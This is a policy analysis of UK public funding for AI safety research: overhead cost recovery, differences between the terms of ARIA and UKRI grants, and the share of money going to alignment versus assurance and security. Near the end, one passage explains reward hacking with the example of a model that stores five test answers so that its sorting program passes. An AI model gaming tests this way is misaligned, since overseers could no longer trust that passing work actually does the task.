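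Refusing the £5.6m would have meant funding about 12 fewer projects, at the average grant size, and most of the ideas in AISI's priority areas have few other sources of funding. Irving argues that AI companies' own safety research falls within a fairly narrow range, which makes outside work on other approaches more valuable. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its grant: it wants to support ideas that may not fit any one company's plans.

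There is no public evidence that a company has influenced an award or held back a result. But outsiders can do little to check, because they cannot see which funder paid for which project or whether any company scored the applications. AISI could publish this information without giving up any funding, and could guarantee every team the right to publish whatever it finds about a donor's models.

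## What a grant costs the university that wins it

The Alignment Project pays 100% of a project's eligible costs, but a university that wins a grant may still have to contribute its own money. UKRI normally pays 80% of the full economic cost, while ARIA is willing to pay all of it. The amount a university receives also depends on how it calculates its costs and which of them the funder accepts.

### How TRAC builds up the full cost

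Under TRAC, a university takes the year's spending from its audited accounts and adds a "margin for sustainability and investment", an estimate of the surplus it needs to stay financially sound in the long run. It bases the margin on six years of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, three actual and three forecast. It then divides the total between teaching, research and other activities, mainly according to how academics spend their time and how much space each activity uses.

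The margin turns the sector's surplus into a deficit. According to the Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026), the English regulator's summary of these returns, UK universities had income of £52.7bn in 2024-25 and spent £51.2bn, leaving a surplus of £1.4bn in their accounts. The margin added £3.9bn to their costs, which produced a deficit of £2.5bn under TRAC. A university with a TRAC deficit is earning less than it needs to keep renewing its buildings and equipment, though it is not necessarily short of cash.

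To price a project, the university converts its indirect and estates costs into a yearly charge for each full-time researcher, which is the same for a new postdoc as for a professor. UKRI's *Funding assurance programme* lists the indirect charge for 2025-26 as £57,503 at the lower quartile and £68,839 at the upper, and the estates charge for non-laboratory space as £7,328 and £11,707. Together, these charges add roughly £65,000 to £81,000 a year to a project's cost for each AI researcher who needs only a desk, about as much as it costs to employ an experienced postdoc.

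These figures depend on academics' own accounts of their time. Ten universities submitted plans for fixing breaches of TRAC's rules in 2024-25, and six of them had problems with their time surveys or workload plans. If academics overstate the hours they spend on research, TRAC overstates the cost of research and understates the cost of teaching.

### What UKRI and ARIA pay

A university that accepts a standard UKRI grant agrees to provide the other 20% from its own resources. However, UKRI pays the full standard stipend and fees for a PhD student attached to a research grant, and the full cost of a social survey that an outside company carries out. Individual funding calls can set other rates.

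UKRI pays its share of directly incurred costs up to the grant's cash limit, and its share of indirect and estates costs based on the university's original estimates. But if the university never fills a post, it has to reduce its claim for the associated overheads. A department that fails to recruit an alignment researcher can therefore lose part of UKRI's contribution to its building costs as well as the salary.

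ARIA pays universities 100% of full economic cost because, it says, its projects may push them beyond their usual pace and incentives, and because a lower rate would favour rich universities, which can better afford to subsidise research. ARIA also reimburses actual costs, so it bears the cost of inflation during the project.

Universities have to justify the full amount. ARIA (2026) accepts TRAC rates if the university can provide evidence for them and an auditor could check them, but it can reject a calculation it finds inadequate. Applicants can instead claim a flat 25% of labour costs plus 5% of other costs. Grant holders must also commission a report from an independent accountant, but can include the fee in their budget.

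ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA2 Phase 1 proposal guidelines* said that financial contributions from applicants were welcome but not required. ARIA's general guidance says it will consider such a contribution as part of the strength of the proposal. A university with money to spare could therefore try to improve its chances by offering some, which fits awkwardly with ARIA's concern for poorer universities.

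### AISI's three schemes

"Eligible costs" in the Alignment Project are narrower than full economic cost. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* gives the host university three ways to claim overheads:

- claim nothing
- claim 20% of labour costs, with no further paperwork
- calculate its own figure, which AISI reviews if the application succeeds

According to the guidance, the 20% option makes a successful application much faster to process. That is attractive to a team with a four-month project and a fixed start date, but the option may cost the university tens of thousands of pounds. AISI does not say whether it will accept TRAC rates under the third option. It wants a full audit trail for the time of everyone whose salary it pays, whereas UKRI will accept an estimate of a senior academic's hours.

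The AI Security Institute pays monthly in arrears, subject to progress reports, though it told applicants that it might make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. It also said asking for more money would not hurt an application if the applicant could justify the request, so a university has no obvious reason to give up overheads to look cheaper.

The Systemic Safety Grants followed UKRI's rules because UKRI handled the payments. The AI Safety Institute referred academic applicants to EPSRC's guidance on costs and said that it would normally pay 80% of subcontractors' costs, so it almost certainly paid 80% of university teams' costs too. It is less clear how the £200,000 limit applied. If it covered only the grant, a university could run a £250,000 project by contributing £50,000. If it covered the project's full cost, the largest grant was £160,000 and the university had to contribute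 £40,000.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) did not give an overhead rate when it announced its cost guidance for the Challenge Fund. The best clue to the fund's rules is AISI's guidance for the Alignment Project, which it had issued by the end of July. If the Challenge Fund worked the same way, universities could recover their direct costs in full, but for overheads had to either accept a low flat rate or negotiate.

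### One project under each set of rules

Suppose a university plans a project with a full economic cost of £300,000, made up of £150,000 for staff, £30,000 for other direct costs, and £120,000 for indirect and estates costs. These figures are invented to show how much the rules matter.

| Funder and overhead rule | Funder pays | University finds |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI, 80% of full economic cost | £240,000 | £60,000 |
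| ARIA, 100% of full economic cost | £300,000 | £0 |
| ARIA, flat rate | £219,000 | £81,000 |
| AISI, 20% of labour costs | £210,000 | £90,000 |
| AISI, no overheads | £180,000 | £120,000 |

AISI's calculated option could pay more than £210,000. It would match what UKRI pays if AISI accepted half of the university's overheads (£60,000), and what ARIA pays if AISI accepted all of them.

The gap can be wider for a junior team. Suppose the £150,000 pays for two years of a postdoc's time at £60,000 a year and a fifth of a year of a professor's at £150,000 a year. At the rates above, those 2.2 years of work would bring overheads of about £143,000 to £177,000. AISI would still pay £30,000 towards them, because its flat rate depends on salaries and not on the number of people who need desks, computers and payroll staff. The university would have to find the remaining £113,000 to £147,000.

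A finance director might still approve the project. The university would have to pay for its buildings and payroll office whether or not it won the grant, and AISI's £210,000 would cover the £180,000 of direct costs with £30,000 to spare. In the short run, the university is probably better off with the grant. But it can't apply this reasoning to every project, because its income still has to cover the buildings and the payroll office.

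Overheads also have to cover failed applications. UKRI does not let universities charge for staff time spent preparing a proposal, because it regards this as an indirect cost. At the 7% success rate of the Alignment Project and the Systemic Safety Grants, universities submit about 14 bids for each one that wins, though most of the bids are short first-stage forms.

### What universities already lose on research

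*Policy update* (Bridges, 2026), a briefing for the Academy of Social Sciences, reported that UK universities lost £6.2bn on research grants in 2023-24. The latest figure, for 2024-25, is £6.3bn. However, the TRAC total includes PhD training and research that universities pay for themselves, as well as grants.

Universities recovered 67.0% of the full cost of research in 2024-25, up from 66.3% the year before. Almost all of the increase comes from a change in method, which moved part of the sustainability margin from research and teaching to student housing. The Office for Students puts the rate at 66.4% under the old method, and the shortfall would have been about £6.5bn.

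Recovery varies a good deal by sponsor. The table covers the whole of the UK in 2024-25, with amounts in millions of pounds.

| Who pays for the research | Full cost | Income | Shortfall | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other government departments | 2,269 | 1,802 | 467 | 79.4% |
| Industry and others | 2,059 | 1,547 | 511 | 75.2% |
| Research councils | 4,371 | 3,063 | 1,307 | 70.1% |
| UK charities | 2,465 | 1,379 | 1,086 | 55.9% |
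| European Union | 619 | 345 | 274 | 55.7% |
| PhD training, all funders | 3,675 | 1,630 | 2,045 | 44.4% |
| The university itself | 3,647 | 580 | 3,068 | 15.9% |

These shortfalls total about £8.8bn. Block grants for research, such as QR funding in England, bring in £2.5bn and reduce the total to £6.3bn. The block grants are slightly larger than the shortfalls on research council and charity projects combined. UKRI may therefore pay an English university, through Research England, part of the 20% that it holds back from a project grant. ARIA's and AISI's awards probably count under "other government departments", where the 70% recovery in the AISI example would be below average.

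The low figure for PhD training matters for centres such as York's. A doctoral centre can bring a department 60 students and considerable prestige, but the university pays for much of the students' supervision.

Universities recover only 70% of the cost of research council projects, although UKRI pays 80% of the budgeted cost. *Invisible Obligations* (Vorley, Roper and Nelles, 2026) lists equipment and facilities, under-costed staff time and inflation among the causes. An applicant might budget fewer hours for a professor than the work will take, to stay under a funding limit. If a project budgeted at £300,000 really cost £342,000, UKRI's £240,000 would cover 70% of it. Inflation has a smaller effect. UKRI currently allows for cost rises of 2.48% a year, and if costs rose by 4% instead, its contribution would cover less than 78% of them by the third year.

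So in practice a UKRI grant may recover about the same share of costs as AISI's flat rate does in the worked example. AISI's terms are still less generous, because a team that underestimates its costs for UKRI would probably underestimate them for AISI too, and recover well below 70%.

### Overseas students and the missing billions

The largest source of cross-subsidy is teaching that the state does not fund, mostly of overseas students. It brought in £12.8bn in 2024-25 and cost £8.7bn, leaving a surplus of £4.1bn. Teaching publicly funded students lost £2.0bn, so that surplus could cover only about half the combined losses on research and home teaching. Investments and donations contributed another £2.0bn, though part of that was gains on investments that universities had not sold. Universities probably absorb much of the remaining £2.5bn shortfall by putting off investment that TRAC assumes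 they will make.

About 32p of each pound in the overseas category is surplus. To cover the £60,000 that UKRI leaves unfunded in the worked example, a university would need about £187,000 of this fee income. At an assumed fee of £30,000 a year, that is roughly six students for a year. Under AISI's flat rate, the university would need nine.

This income is uneven. In England and Northern Ireland, the number of taught postgraduates from abroad fell by 14.7% in 2024-25, while overseas undergraduates rose by 1.3%. The Office for Students (2026) reports that English universities expect stronger surpluses from 2026-27. But their forecasts rely on a large rise in student recruitment, and universities have missed such forecasts before.

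According to the Office for Students' *OfS warns against persistent over-optimism*, 35.8% of institutions reported a deficit in 2024-25, and the share is expected to reach 42.7% in 2025-26. These are ordinary deficits, calculated without TRAC's margin. Wonkhe's *The financial state of the sector in England for 2026* (2026) reports that finances improved at smaller and specialist institutions but continued to worsen at larger ones, including research-focused universities. This is bad news for AI safety because large research universities lead most of the grants.

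Some universities are already cutting support for research. Bridges cites a survey of finance leaders at 74 English universities by the Innovation and Research Caucus, a research group that studies innovation policy, which found that 35.6% were reducing support for research facilities and equipment and 36.8% were scaling back internal research consortia. These figures are not specific to computer science, but a safety group that relies on its department's shared computers, or on a university institute that brings philosophers and engineers together, could lose that support even while its own grant continues. Spending on restructuring, including redundancies, also rose 47% in England and Northern Ireland, to £243m.

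### UKRI's attempts to close the gap

UKRI has kept the 80% rate and is trying to make sure universities actually receive it. UKRI's *Research financial sustainability* (2026) lists the main changes. Since April 2025 UKRI has paid 80% of the cost of all equipment, with some exceptions. It has also raised the threshold for treating a purchase as capital equipment from £10,000 to £25,000, so a £20,000 server for running experiments on models now counts as an ordinary project cost. UKRI has raised its inflation allowance from 0.81% to 2.48%, and since April 2026 it can reimburse the cost of supporting a disabled researcher when the need arises after a grant has started.

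UKRI also now says that universities should not offer extra money in their applications to make a bid look stronger, and that reviewers must ignore any such offers. This rule is better for poorer universities than ARIA's, even though ARIA pays more.

In July 2026 UKRI addressed under-costing in *Accurately costing projects to improve research financial sustainability*, which tells applicants to include all the time and resources they need and calls it misleading to think that assessors prefer cheaper bids. Applicants may not be convinced, because when fewer than one in five bids succeeds, they have good reason to ask for less. If a scheme caps the award, they must still choose between a smaller project and an optimistic budget.

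UKRI raised the minimum stipend for PhD students by 8% in 2025-26 and 4.6% in 2026-27. These increases help students but don't help cover the university's costs. UKRI has also promised to improve the fee it pays universities, which would help with those costs.

### Would paying in full mean fewer projects?

The usual argument against paying 100% of a project's cost is that the funder's budget would support less research. With £1.2m, a funder can pay 80% of the cost of five £300,000 projects or the whole cost of four. The effect would be larger across the research councils because they cover a smaller share of the cost. In 2024-25, they paid £3.1bn towards research that cost £4.4bn. If they had paid the full cost from the same budget, they would have supported 30% less research. Supporting the same amount would have required another £1.3bn a year, and an increase of that size is unlikely while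 UKRI's budget for curiosity-driven research is flat.

Even with the milder step of accurate costing, where universities stop understating their costs and the research councils pay a true 80% of them, the same budget would support about 12% less research.

But the universities in effect pay for the fifth project in the example. They contribute £60,000 to each of the five, or £300,000 in total, which is the cost of one whole project. If the funder paid for four in full, the universities would keep that £300,000 and could use it to run a fifth themselves. That would produce the same amount of research, and the universities would choose the subject of the fifth project.

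If a funder paid the full cost of a project, the university might not spend the savings on research, since many universities have deficits to close, and if it did, it might not choose AI safety. A funder that mainly wants as much safety research as possible therefore has a reason to pay 80%, but it will get that research only from universities that can afford the other 20%. UKRI itself warned in 2025 that the gap between funding and costs could lead to less research, of lower quality. ARIA's approach of paying the full cost is more expensive per project, but it lets a university with a good team and no surplus accept the award.

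## How ARIA awards and research council grants differ in control and terms

ARIA pays a larger share of a university's costs than UKRI does and expects far more say over the research. It reviews most projects every quarter and can change their goals during the work, while a research council usually leaves its grant holders to get on with it. The written terms are more alike than this suggests, and UKRI's are harsher on a few points.

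### Who sets the question and who chooses

In EPSRC's open competition, researchers choose their own question. UKRI sometimes sets the subject, as it did for RAi UK, but applicants still design the project. At ARIA, the programme director chooses the subject. Directors ask researchers to comment on it before publishing a thesis that sets out the programme's aims, and outside experts advise the executives who approve it. Academics can then apply, but their work has to fit the director's plan.

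Applications to an ARIA programme normally have two stages (ARIA, 2024). The director and at least one outside reviewer read a concept paper of up to three pages, and ARIA encourages or discourages a full proposal. At least three experts besides the director then assess the full proposals, but "no expert reviewer has the power to advance or reject candidates". The director chooses the projects that work best together and defends the choice at an internal meeting, and the chief executive approves it. For the machine-learning award that it later cancelled, ARIA also planned for reviewers to meet the shortlisted teams.

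EPSRC involves more people in funding decisions than ARIA does. Specialists review each proposal, the applicant replies to their comments, and a panel of mostly academics ranks the proposals. UKRI expects grant holders to review other people's proposals in return.

Research councils and ARIA are likely to differ most on proposals that divide experts. Suppose five reviewers score one proposal 6, 6, 6, 2 and 2 out of 6, and another 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4. The second has the higher average, 4.6 against 4.4. Research council panels do more than average scores, but a proposal with two hostile reviews is hard to rank near the top. An ARIA director can still fund the first proposal, and ARIA says it expects proposals to be strong on some criteria and weak on others.

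Unsuccessful applicants learn more from EPSRC than from ARIA because they have seen EPSRC's reviews. In early 2026 ARIA still offered some feedback, ranging from general themes to comments on individual applications, but it now gives none.

ARIA is usually faster than the research councils. It planned to notify the first winners of its cybersecurity call ten weeks after the call opened, whereas an EPSRC decision commonly takes six months or more. This speed can leave a university little time to accept an award. ARIA's *How to speak about climate cooling* (2025), a grant letter to University College London (UCL), is dated 19 August. UCL had until 22 August to accept, and the project started on 25 August.

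### Grant or contract?

A university funded by ARIA normally signs a grant agreement, which is legally binding and often called a "contract". ARIA uses this form because of the Subsidy Control Act, which limits public support that could give a business an unfair advantage. The Act's rules apply to "enterprises", organisations that offer goods or services on a market. A university's ordinary academic research does not count as offering these, so ARIA uses its standard grant agreement even when the work is fairly applied.

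A true research contract is for an enterprise doing applied research and development, which ARIA (2024) describes as work "at the direction of and for the benefit of ARIA's programmes". The recipient can charge a profit margin of up to 10%, which no grant allows, and must offer government bodies a discount on resulting products for a time. A university could receive a contract if the applicant were a unit that does commercial research for clients. An enterprise doing basic research gets a separate kind of grant.

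### Reporting, payment and changes of plan

The table compares the main terms in ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) with those of an ordinary research council grant.

| | ARIA programme award | Research council grant |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Within 30 days of the agreed date | Up to six months after the agreed date |
| Changes by the team | Written agreement for any change to the agreed activities | Consultation on major changes |
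| Progress reports | Every quarter | Outputs entered online, with other updates if UKRI asks |
| Payment | Monthly or quarterly in arrears, with evidence of spending | To a schedule, with a final settlement |
| End of project | Closure report and accountant's report | Spending statement, and occasionally a separate report |
| Early termination | 60 days' notice from either side | Reasonable notice from UKRI |
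| Redundancy costs after termination | ARIA may pay for named staff hired for the project | UKRI does not pay |

ARIA's cybersecurity projects last up to 15 months, but UCL's grant runs for 45 months. Research council grants often last about three years. UKRI now allows at most six months of extensions in total for problems such as slow recruitment, but it allows more time for parental or sick leave.

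ARIA estimates that reporting to it takes two to four hours a quarter, plus an hour's meeting. Over three years, that is 36 to 60 hours. The team must also supply evidence for every item costing more than £100. After each review, ARIA rates the project green, amber or red. It expects many projects to spend much of their time on amber, which means credible progress with known uncertainties.

Research councils give grant holders more freedom than ARIA does. UKRI lets them spend the money "in such a manner as to best carry out the research" without asking. They must consult UKRI before adding or dropping a work package or changing the fundamental question, but not before changing the number of staff. In its drafting notes, ARIA recommends describing the activities loosely enough to leave teams some flexibility, so its rule may be less strict in practice than it looks.

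### The power to redirect or stop a project

After a quarterly review, ARIA can raise or cut the grant, redefine the project's goals, require the team to fix a problem, or end the agreement. A university can argue its case but can't unreasonably refuse a change that ARIA requests.

In the 2024 letter, every such change needs a written variation signed by both sides. The version that UCL received in 2025 no longer includes changes to the size of the grant in this requirement, but another clause still says that agreed changes to the amount go into a written variation. It is therefore unclear whether ARIA can cut a grant without the university's signature.

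UKRI can also end a grant at any time. It can change a grant's value because of inflation or government decisions about UKRI's budget, and it can rewrite its standard terms for grants that are already running, whereas ARIA needs the university's signature to change its terms. The practical difference is that ARIA holds a meeting every three months at which stopping the project is an option, and UKRI does not.

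ARIA uses these powers. For example, it changed Safeguarded AI in 2025-26. It also planned a £13.45m second call "to pivot funding" in another programme, Forecasting Tipping Points (ARIA, 2026).

When ARIA ends a grant through no fault of the university, it pays certain unavoidable costs, such as cancelling a subcontract. It may also pay redundancy costs for staff who were hired for the project and named in the letter, so a university has good reason to name its postdocs there.

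### Who owns the results

A university owns what it creates with an ARIA grant unless its policy gives ownership to individual researchers. Under the 2025 letter, it can also agree that a partner will own some of the results. The conditions apply mainly when someone tries to make money from the results.

If a researcher on the project wants to commercialise the work, the university must give that person a chance to negotiate a licence or purchase on reasonable terms before it approaches an unconnected company.

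Under ARIA's terms, a university that licenses or transfers its results to a start-up can take up to 10% of the shares or charge a royalty, but not both. The royalty is at most 2% of net sales and applies only to sales above a total of £50m. A high-margin product with £60m in total net sales would therefore earn the university at most £200,000. ARIA justifies these limits by noting that it has already paid the full cost of the research.

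The university does not need ARIA's permission to license results to foreign buyers, but it must collect an additional 25% for ARIA, so a licence that would otherwise cost £100,000 costs the buyer £125,000. The fee depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent company is based. A licence to Google DeepMind in London would incur it because its parent, Alphabet, is American. Most of the largest AI companies are also foreign, so the fee could apply if they wanted to license a safety tool.

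Under UKRI's terms, the organisation that generates the results owns them, and there is no fee on foreign licences. However, UKRI reserves the right to keep ownership in individual cases.

ARIA also asks for 30 days' notice of publication where practicable, and at least 48 hours, to allow discussion of whether to apply for a patent first. The clause does not give ARIA a veto. Programmes can set their own ownership rules. The theory that Safeguarded AI funds is meant to be free for anyone to use, so the licensing terms may matter little to those teams.

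### PhD students when ARIA stops early

A PhD usually lasts longer than an ARIA project. ARIA decides at the application stage whether to fund the whole PhD, and may agree if the project covers most of it. If ARIA has agreed and then ends the project early, it keeps paying the student until the planned end of the PhD, but the student and supervisor have to adapt the research.

ARIA's promise of student funding is valuable, but it depends on ARIA's agreement at the start. A student on a 15-month cybersecurity project would have a weak case for four years of funding. The promise appears in ARIA's online guidance but not in its standard grant letter, so a cautious supervisor would ask ARIA to add it. UKRI makes no equivalent promise in its standard terms for research grants and offers only to negotiate over outstanding commitments, though students in doctoral centres have separate training grants.

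### One proposal by two routes

A lecturer might want to verify a "permission checker", a small program that decides which files and websites an AI agent may open. The project would take three years, employ one postdoc and cost £600,000.

She can apply to EPSRC whenever she is ready. Reviewers question whether the checker is realistic, she replies, and the panel ranks her proposal high enough for funding. The university has ten working days to accept the offer and can delay the start by up to six months, which gives her time to recruit.

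In the second year, a company releases an AI model that can do most of the postdoc's planned proofs in an afternoon. The lecturer can use the model to verify a larger checker without asking anyone. If she decides it would be more interesting to study whether people can write the right permissions, she has to consult UKRI, which may want a revised proposal. She could also ignore the new model and carry on with the proofs by hand, and UKRI would probably not notice until she reported her results.

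When the grant ends, the university has three months to submit its spending statement. If the statement is late, UKRI takes back 20% of what it paid, or about £96,000 of a £480,000 grant. If the statement is still missing after six months, UKRI takes back everything.

A researcher who wants ARIA to fund her work on permission checkers first has to wait for a programme that wants them. She sends a concept paper and, if ARIA encourages her, writes a full proposal. If she wins, she negotiates milestones with ARIA and has to start within 30 days of the agreed date, which is difficult unless she already has a postdoc. The university spends about £50,000 on the project each quarter before it can claim, and may be owed about £70,000 by the time ARIA pays.

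When the new AI model comes out, the director raises it at the next quarterly review. He might give her more money for computing and a much harder target, such as verifying the whole system around the checker. Or he might conclude that companies will now do this work anyway and end the project with 60 days' notice. If he gave notice in month 14, the project would end in month 16, and 20 months of the postdoc's planned work would be unfunded.

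If the project runs to completion, the researcher fills in a short questionnaire on its results and lessons, and an accountant checks the spending. For years afterwards, ARIA can ask about the work's impact, and it can audit the grant for up to seven years.

### Who receives the money

Universities receive a smaller share of ARIA's funding than of UKRI's. ARIA gives the following breakdown, by value, of the research funding it awarded across all its programmes in 2025-26.

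| Recipient | Share |
|---|---|
| Universities | 38.3% |
| Non-profit organisations | 28.5% |
| Companies | 21.4% |
| Public sector organisations | 11.5% |
| Individuals | 0.3% |

Universities probably receive more than half of what UKRI invests each year. Their £3.1bn of research council income and about £2bn of QR funding make up roughly 55% of the total, before counting PhD training. The rest includes Innovate UK's grants to companies and UKRI's own research facilities.

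ARIA's programmes vary widely around its average. Universities, including foreign ones, lead 16 of the 22 theory projects in Safeguarded AI. University applicants to ARIA may still have to compete with start-ups or specialist non-profits, whereas at EPSRC they compete mostly with other universities.

### The case for each model

The best argument for ARIA's model is that AI changes faster than a three-year plan can. In the example, paying a postdoc for another year of proofs that a commercial model could produce in an afternoon would waste money. A director can also move money to successful projects, as ARIA appears to have done when it more than doubled a Birmingham grant.

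There is little evidence that this produces better research. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, cites a team that took a battery for Arctic observation from concept to field-ready prototype in three months, compared with up to four years through traditional routes. But this is ARIA's own estimate for one project, and she uses it to show the value of engineering help from a partner company. HACMS, the American verification programme that Fisher led, is more relevant because she ran it as a programme manager. It shows that the model can work in this field, but a well-known success is weak evidence of how the average programme performs.

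Most of ARIA's programmes are too new to have many finished projects to compare with similar ones funded by EPSRC. A fair comparison would also have to include the projects that directors stopped, since some might have succeeded.

One argument for research councils is that a single mistake affects fewer projects. If an ARIA director misjudges what AI companies will do next, every team in the programme may change course for the same bad reason. EPSRC's reviewers make mistakes too, but different people judge different proposals, and a bad decision about one does not redirect the others. EPSRC grants also suit slow theoretical work, which can look unpromising for two years before it produces a result. However, the team has to persuade a panel first, and UKRI now rejects about four in five applications.

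ARIA's small "opportunity seed" grants are a partial compromise. They pay £10,000 to £500,000 for up to three years, and ARIA says recipients can pursue the research as they think best. Selection is still personal, typically involving a 30-minute video call between a shortlisted applicant and the director, followed by approval from the chief executive (ARIA, 2024). Recipients report every quarter.

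Researchers can use both systems. Radu Calinescu at the University of York has led projects funded by UKRI and by ARIA. Neither funder will pay for work that another grant already covers, but ARIA accepts that other funders may support related research. A verification group could therefore use a research council grant for a question that needs several years, and apply to ARIA for a tool it could build before the next AI model made the plan obsolete.

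## Whether the money favours assurance and security over alignment

Since 2020, UKRI, ARIA and AISI have awarded roughly £190m through schemes with an explicit AI safety aim. About £27m of that, or 14%, went to a scheme for alignment research. Assurance received more than four times as much, and AI security up to one and a half times as much. The money therefore favours assurance and security, but how strongly depends on what is counted. Reasonable choices could put alignment's share at 11% or at just over half.

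### A rule for sorting the schemes

The simplest rule is to sort each scheme into alignment, assurance, AI security or systemic safety by what the funder asked researchers to do in its call. A scheme with several aims goes under its main one. A scheme appears twice only if the funder published a separate sum for each part.

This section takes its distinction between alignment and assurance from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). According to the paper, much current research treats alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", while assurance means determining whether a system performs as expected. For example, retraining a model to stop it lying is alignment research, and measuring how often it still lies is assurance.

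Schemes for AI research in general do not count, even if some of the winners work on safety. This excludes UKRI's nine hubs, the Turing AI Fellowships and the two new laboratories. *Oxford and UCL to lead £60m drive to make AI cheaper* (Young, 2026) describes the laboratories as a project to develop AI that more businesses and public services can afford. York's doctoral centre also won its money in a general competition, but York wrote safety into its bid, so the centre can be classified by its bid instead of the call.

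| Scheme | What the call asked for | Category | Awarded (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) | Reliable robots, vehicles and software | Assurance | 33 |
| Responsible AI UK | Responsible and trustworthy AI | Assurance | 35 |
| York doctoral centre | Lifelong safety assurance | Assurance | About 10 |
| Safeguarded AI, except cybersecurity | Mathematical guarantees of safety | Assurance | About 37 |
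| Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity | Software proved secure against attack | AI security | 22 |
| Scaling Trust | Secure dealings between AI agents | AI security | Up to 20 |
| Challenge Fund | Answers to open questions in AI security | AI security | Not known |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Resilience of society to AI risks | Systemic safety | Up to 4 |
| BRAID, 2024 funding | Responsible AI in policy and practice | Systemic safety | 2 |
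| Alignment Project | AI that reliably acts as intended | Alignment | 27 |

That makes £115m for assurance (61%), £42m for AI security (22%), £27m for alignment (14%) and £6m for systemic safety (3%).

Several of the sums are estimates. York's figure is an average share of the £117m for 12 doctoral centres. The £37m is Safeguarded AI's £59m minus the cybersecurity awards, although ARIA's separate call budgets add up to about £45m. The Scaling Trust figure assumes that all nine first projects received the maximum grant. The Challenge Fund adds nothing to the total, but if AISI had spent the fund's whole £5m on alignment, alignment's share would still be only 16%.

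Sorting by funding call can misplace individual projects. The AI Security Institute says its Systemic Safety Grants include work to help AI systems make "safer and more aligned choices", which describes Hawes and Chang's project at Oxford. Moving that project to alignment would shift at most £200,000. Responsible AI UK is harder to classify, because its research on policing looks more like systemic safety than assurance. Moving the whole consortium to systemic safety would substantially change the balance between those two categories, but alignment's share would stay at 14%.

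### How the hard cases change the answer

| What changes | Alignment (£m) | Total (£m) | Alignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 190 | 14% |
| Count only British public money in the Alignment Project | At most 21 | At most 184 | At most 11% |
| Leave out TAS | 27 | 157 | 17% |
| Leave out TAS and Responsible AI UK | 27 | 122 | 22% |
| Count Safeguarded AI, except cybersecurity, as alignment | 64 | 190 | 34% |
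| Do that and leave out TAS | 64 | 157 | 41% |
| Do that and leave out both consortia | 64 | 122 | 52% |

TAS mainly studied robots and vehicles, so leaving it out is easy to defend if the question is about frontier models. But TAS was publicly funded to make AI safe, and funding it left less money for other subjects.

Nobody outside the Alignment Project knows how much of its money comes from British public funds, so the £21m in the table is an upper limit. If the true figure were £10m, alignment's share would be 6%.

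TAS, Responsible AI UK and the York centre spend nearly all their money in Britain, while the Alignment Project's 60 projects are spread over eight countries. If a third of them were British and of average size, British alignment researchers would have about £9m.

The answer depends most on how Safeguarded AI is classified, and there are good arguments for calling it alignment. According to Ammann, the original thesis aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, which would reduce the risks from advanced AI. Alignment researchers are also concerned about those risks. She also wants the programme's interfaces to support "scalable oversight", which means letting people supervise work that AI systems do much faster than they can. This is a standard topic in alignment, and AISI's research priorities include one version of it, debate between AI systems.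 One of the 22 theory projects on ARIA's list, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", led by Vanessa Kosoy at the non-profit ALTER, would fit easily into the Alignment Project.

Proofs may also help to train better-behaved models. Dalrymple told ARIA that AI companies could use the programme's open-source tools in training, because a proof checker gives feedback that is much harder to "reward hack". Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task. For example, a model rewarded for writing a list-sorting program that passes five tests could write one that only stores the five answers. If the model also had to prove that its program sorts every possible list, storing those answers would not be enough.

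Even so, assurance is the better label, because the gatekeeper is supposed to work whatever the AI's aims are. A proof about a sorting program does not show what the model would do when asked for advice, a task for which nobody can write a complete specification. Ammann treats alignment as something the programme needs from elsewhere. She writes that how much AI can help the programme depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are", and that her team is watching whether alignment methods keep working as models improve.

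Someone who disagreed could still count the £37m as alignment funding, but not the cybersecurity awards. Those are meant to make ordinary software resist attack, and a secure login program does not change the behaviour of the model trying to break in.

### The case that funders lean towards assurance and security

UKRI's two consortia account for £68m of the £115m for assurance. Their age partly explains this, but UKRI has had time to change its priorities, and its 2026 AI strategy still favours assurance over alignment.

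ARIA's more recent choices also favour assurance and security. In 2025 and 2026 it redirected money to verification tools and then to cybersecurity. Its two open calls in this field are both for security. One accepts applications for cybersecurity projects at any time and reviews them every quarter, and the other, a call under Scaling Trust, is also rolling. The Alignment Project is closed, so a British academic looking for a dedicated scheme in late 2026 would find none for alignment.

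AISI's new name also worried some outside analysts. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, accepted in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that the change might be in name only, but saw a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". It pointed out that "security" usually implies an adversary, whereas "safety" also covers things that go wrong by themselves. That distinction matters for alignment because a model can acquire a harmful aim in training without anyone attacking it. In a blunter press article, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) recalled that the government had founded the institute partly to study the loss of control over a superintelligent system.

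Economic policy gives ministers a reason to prefer research that helps people adopt AI. When AISI launched the Challenge Fund, the AI minister, Feryal Clark, told Government Technology that it would protect infrastructure while "removing barriers to adoption". According to Hürriyet Daily News, the government argued again in October 2026 that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand AI-enabled threats. Assurance and security fit this purpose well. A hospital can use a safety certificate when it buys an AI system, for example, but has no obvious use for theoretical alignment research such as a theorem about honest debate.

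EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds up four items announced that month: £165m for biosecurity, £120m for AISI, £70m for a centre that tracks software vulnerabilities and £60m for a national "cyber shield". Together they come to more than twice the total in the table of awards. None has alignment as its stated purpose, though AISI could spend some of its £120m on alignment. Most of the money is not research funding for universities.

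### The case against

AISI announced the Alignment Project five months after it became the AI Security Institute, so the new name probably did not mean giving up on alignment. The fund offered larger grants than AISI's earlier schemes and welcomed theory with no immediate security use. It was also the largest of the schemes that made awards in 2026. It awarded £27m, against £22m for ARIA's cybersecurity projects and at most £20m for Scaling Trust, so alignment received at least 39% of the three schemes' total. Including the £18m that ARIA moved into verification tools would lower that share.

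Ministers' statements about the renaming also fit this reading. Kyle ended his letter to the Commons science committee by warning that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the government must not ignore this. Hogarth's emphasis on alignment at the launch of the Challenge Fund is also consistent with this reading.

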